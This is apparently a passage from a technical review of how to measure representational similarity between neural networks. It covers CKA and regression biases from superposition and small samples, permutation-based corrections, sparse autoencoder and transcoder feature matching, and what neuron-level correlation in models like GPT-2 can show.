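| Two neurons rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,072 neurons rotated at random | 0.065 | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron split over four | 0.50 | 1 from the four to the one, 0.25 in reverse | 0.50 |
| Six features in four neurons | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

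All three measures handle rotation, but superposition also lowers regression and CKA scores. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect for two networks that store the same n features in m neurons. If each network combines the features at random and independently of the other, and m is much smaller than n, CKA is approximately m/n. Two layers of 3,072 neurons that held the same 30,000 features would therefore have a CKA of only about 0.1.

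Liu and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks that share only some of their features. A pair with partial overlap could have a higher CKA than a pair with identical features if the second pair compressed its features more. A ranking of pairs by CKA could therefore be wrong about which pairs share more features. Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that features are uncorrelated and that the two networks combine them in unrelated ways. Networks with the same architecture and training data may combine features in related ways, which would reduce the effect.

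### Sample size for whole layers

Whole-layer measures need more tokens than a single correlation, and small samples can inflate them severely. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual CKA of two unrelated layers is above zero and grows with the number of neurons d divided by the number of samples n. For uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, CKA is about d/(n + d). Regression has the same problem if the researcher measures R² on the tokens used for fitting. The table shows this inflation for two unrelated layers of 3,072 neurons, assuming independent tokens.

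| Tokens | Best-match r | Regression R² on the fitted tokens | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 1 million | 0.0036 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |

With 1,000 tokens, unrelated layers would look strongly similar by both CKA and CCA. CCA would also report some perfect correlations between these layers for any sample of fewer than about 6,000 tokens, because the two layers together have about that many neurons. In real layers, correlations among neurons usually reduce the inflation of CKA, but dependence between tokens increases it.

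Testing a regression on held-out documents removes the inflation. Researchers use corrected estimators for CKA. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a debiased CKA because the ordinary version can be high even for random representations.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure:

1. Shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two networks many times and compute the score each time.
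2. Take a high percentile of these scores as the threshold.
3. Set any real score below the threshold to 0, and rescale the rest so that the maximum is still 1.

If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle needs to include the same search, because deeper networks have more pairs and the highest score expected by chance is therefore higher. When Gröger and colleagues applied the correction, much of the reported evidence that larger networks converge on the same representation disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours. For text, a researcher should shuffle whole sequences here too, because the method assumes the samples are exchangeable.

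Recording only some of a layer's neurons causes the opposite error. Chun and colleagues show that it makes the standard corrected CKA too low. If two identical representations have 300 equally important dimensions and a study samples 200 neurons from each, the expected value is about 0.40 instead of 1. Neuroscientists can't avoid sampling neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks usually record every neuron, but they would have the same problem if they used a random subset to save computation. The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose corrects for sampling both inputs and neurons.

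Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend the related distance in the title for small samples, because it does have one. They bound the variance of their estimate by a constant times

distance² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

M is the number of inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons. With 10,000 inputs and 3,072 neurons in each layer, the neurons contribute 0.00065 to ε and the inputs 0.0001, so adding more inputs would improve the bound very little. This calculation treats the neurons as a random sample from a larger population, which is natural for a brain recording but debatable for a complete layer of a trained network. The distance has no fixed maximum, so a single value is harder to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

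### Matching features instead of neurons

If superposition hides shared features, one remedy is to separate the features, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do, and then match them. *Superposition disentanglement* shows that, in theory, if the features are sparse enough and each has a distinct enough pattern over the neurons, an exact recovery method would find the same features in both networks, and every matched pair would have a correlation of 1.

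Matching autoencoder features instead of neurons often raises the average correlation, but not always. In the networks that compressed 64 features, it raised the correlation sharply with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it with 8, perhaps because those networks had few features in common. The same paper compared separately trained copies of two image classifiers. The correlation rose in both layers tested of a vision transformer, but in ResNet50, a convolutional network, it rose in a late layer and fell in an intermediate one. Apparently, the autoencoder's own errors can outweigh the benefit where neurons already correspond fairly closely to single features.

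Comparisons across different models give similar results. Liu and colleagues found that one vision model's autoencoder features usually predicted another model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly and rewarded features that could reconstruct both models' activations, which probably explains some of the improvement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared the nearest neighbours of inputs in different models and found that these typically agree more when computed from sparse features than from the dense activations the features come from, especially between image and text models.

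The main difficulty is that autoencoders don't find all the same features even in the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of autoencoders on one layer's activations, using the same data but different random initializations. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of both their incoming and their outgoing weights was at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B with a larger autoencoder. Some of the unshared features had clear interpretations.

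If two autoencoders trained on the same network share 42% of their features, then finding 42% shared between two different networks is no evidence that the networks differ. A study that matches features across networks should therefore report the percentage shared between autoencoders trained on the same network as a baseline.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average is much higher than the shares that Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the outgoing weights to match, so the amount of overlap depends on the criterion as well as the networks.

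The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to surface forms such as parts of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also occupied a lower-dimensional space that was largely the same across autoencoders. Li and colleagues described the same pattern in image classifiers, where networks shared a subspace but used different basis vectors for it.

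Another approach is to train one dictionary of features for several models, so that feature j is designed to mean the same thing in each. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for language models and computes the Pearson correlation between feature j's activations in two models. It includes tokens on which the feature is inactive in one or both models, because firing in only one model is a real disagreement. As a control, it finds each feature's best match between separately trained dictionaries, requiring both features to fire at least ten times. Several features may share a match, so the control is an upper limit for any one-to-one matching between separate dictionaries.

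Correlating features this way brings back most of the problems of correlating neurons, because the features are sparse and the search covers many candidates.

### The case for correlating neurons anyway

Researchers who correlate neurons can reply that they never took a low r as proof that two networks differ. Gurnee and colleagues expected most neurons to mix several features and were looking for the exceptions. They also compared models with the same architecture and training data, the most favourable conditions for finding recurring neurons, so that the share they found would be a rough upper bound for less similar models.

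Dravid and colleagues propose that the other neurons fail to match because only the most important features get a mostly dedicated neuron, while the other features are mixed in ways that differ between networks. The matched neurons, a minority that grows with model size, were also more selective than the unmatched ones, and in larger models they increasingly specialised in areas such as code and mathematics.

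Work on transcoders gives this view some independent support. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starts on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single neurons. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and just under half of those corresponded to single neurons. Researchers could therefore have found many of the reproducible features by looking at neurons, at least in this layer. In early layers, few transcoder features corresponded to neurons, so neuron correlation probably misses more there.

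Correlating neurons can give a researcher a list of neurons worth studying, but the share that match is not a reliable measure of how much two networks have in common. In GPT-2 medium, 1.27% of neurons are universal, and this could be true whether separately trained copies of the model share nearly all their features or only a small part of them. The matched neurons are also an unrepresentative sample of those features, because a feature produces a match only if it is important enough to get a neuron nearly to itself in both networks.

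To help show what the unmatched neurons contain, a researcher could take each neuron below the threshold in one copy of GPT-2 medium, fit a regression that predicts its activation from all 4,096 neurons of the corresponding layer in another copy, and measure R² on held-out documents. A high R² for a neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the other network has the same information in a different arrangement. A low R² would be harder to interpret, because superposition can lower it even when the two networks have the same features, as in the example with six features and four neurons.
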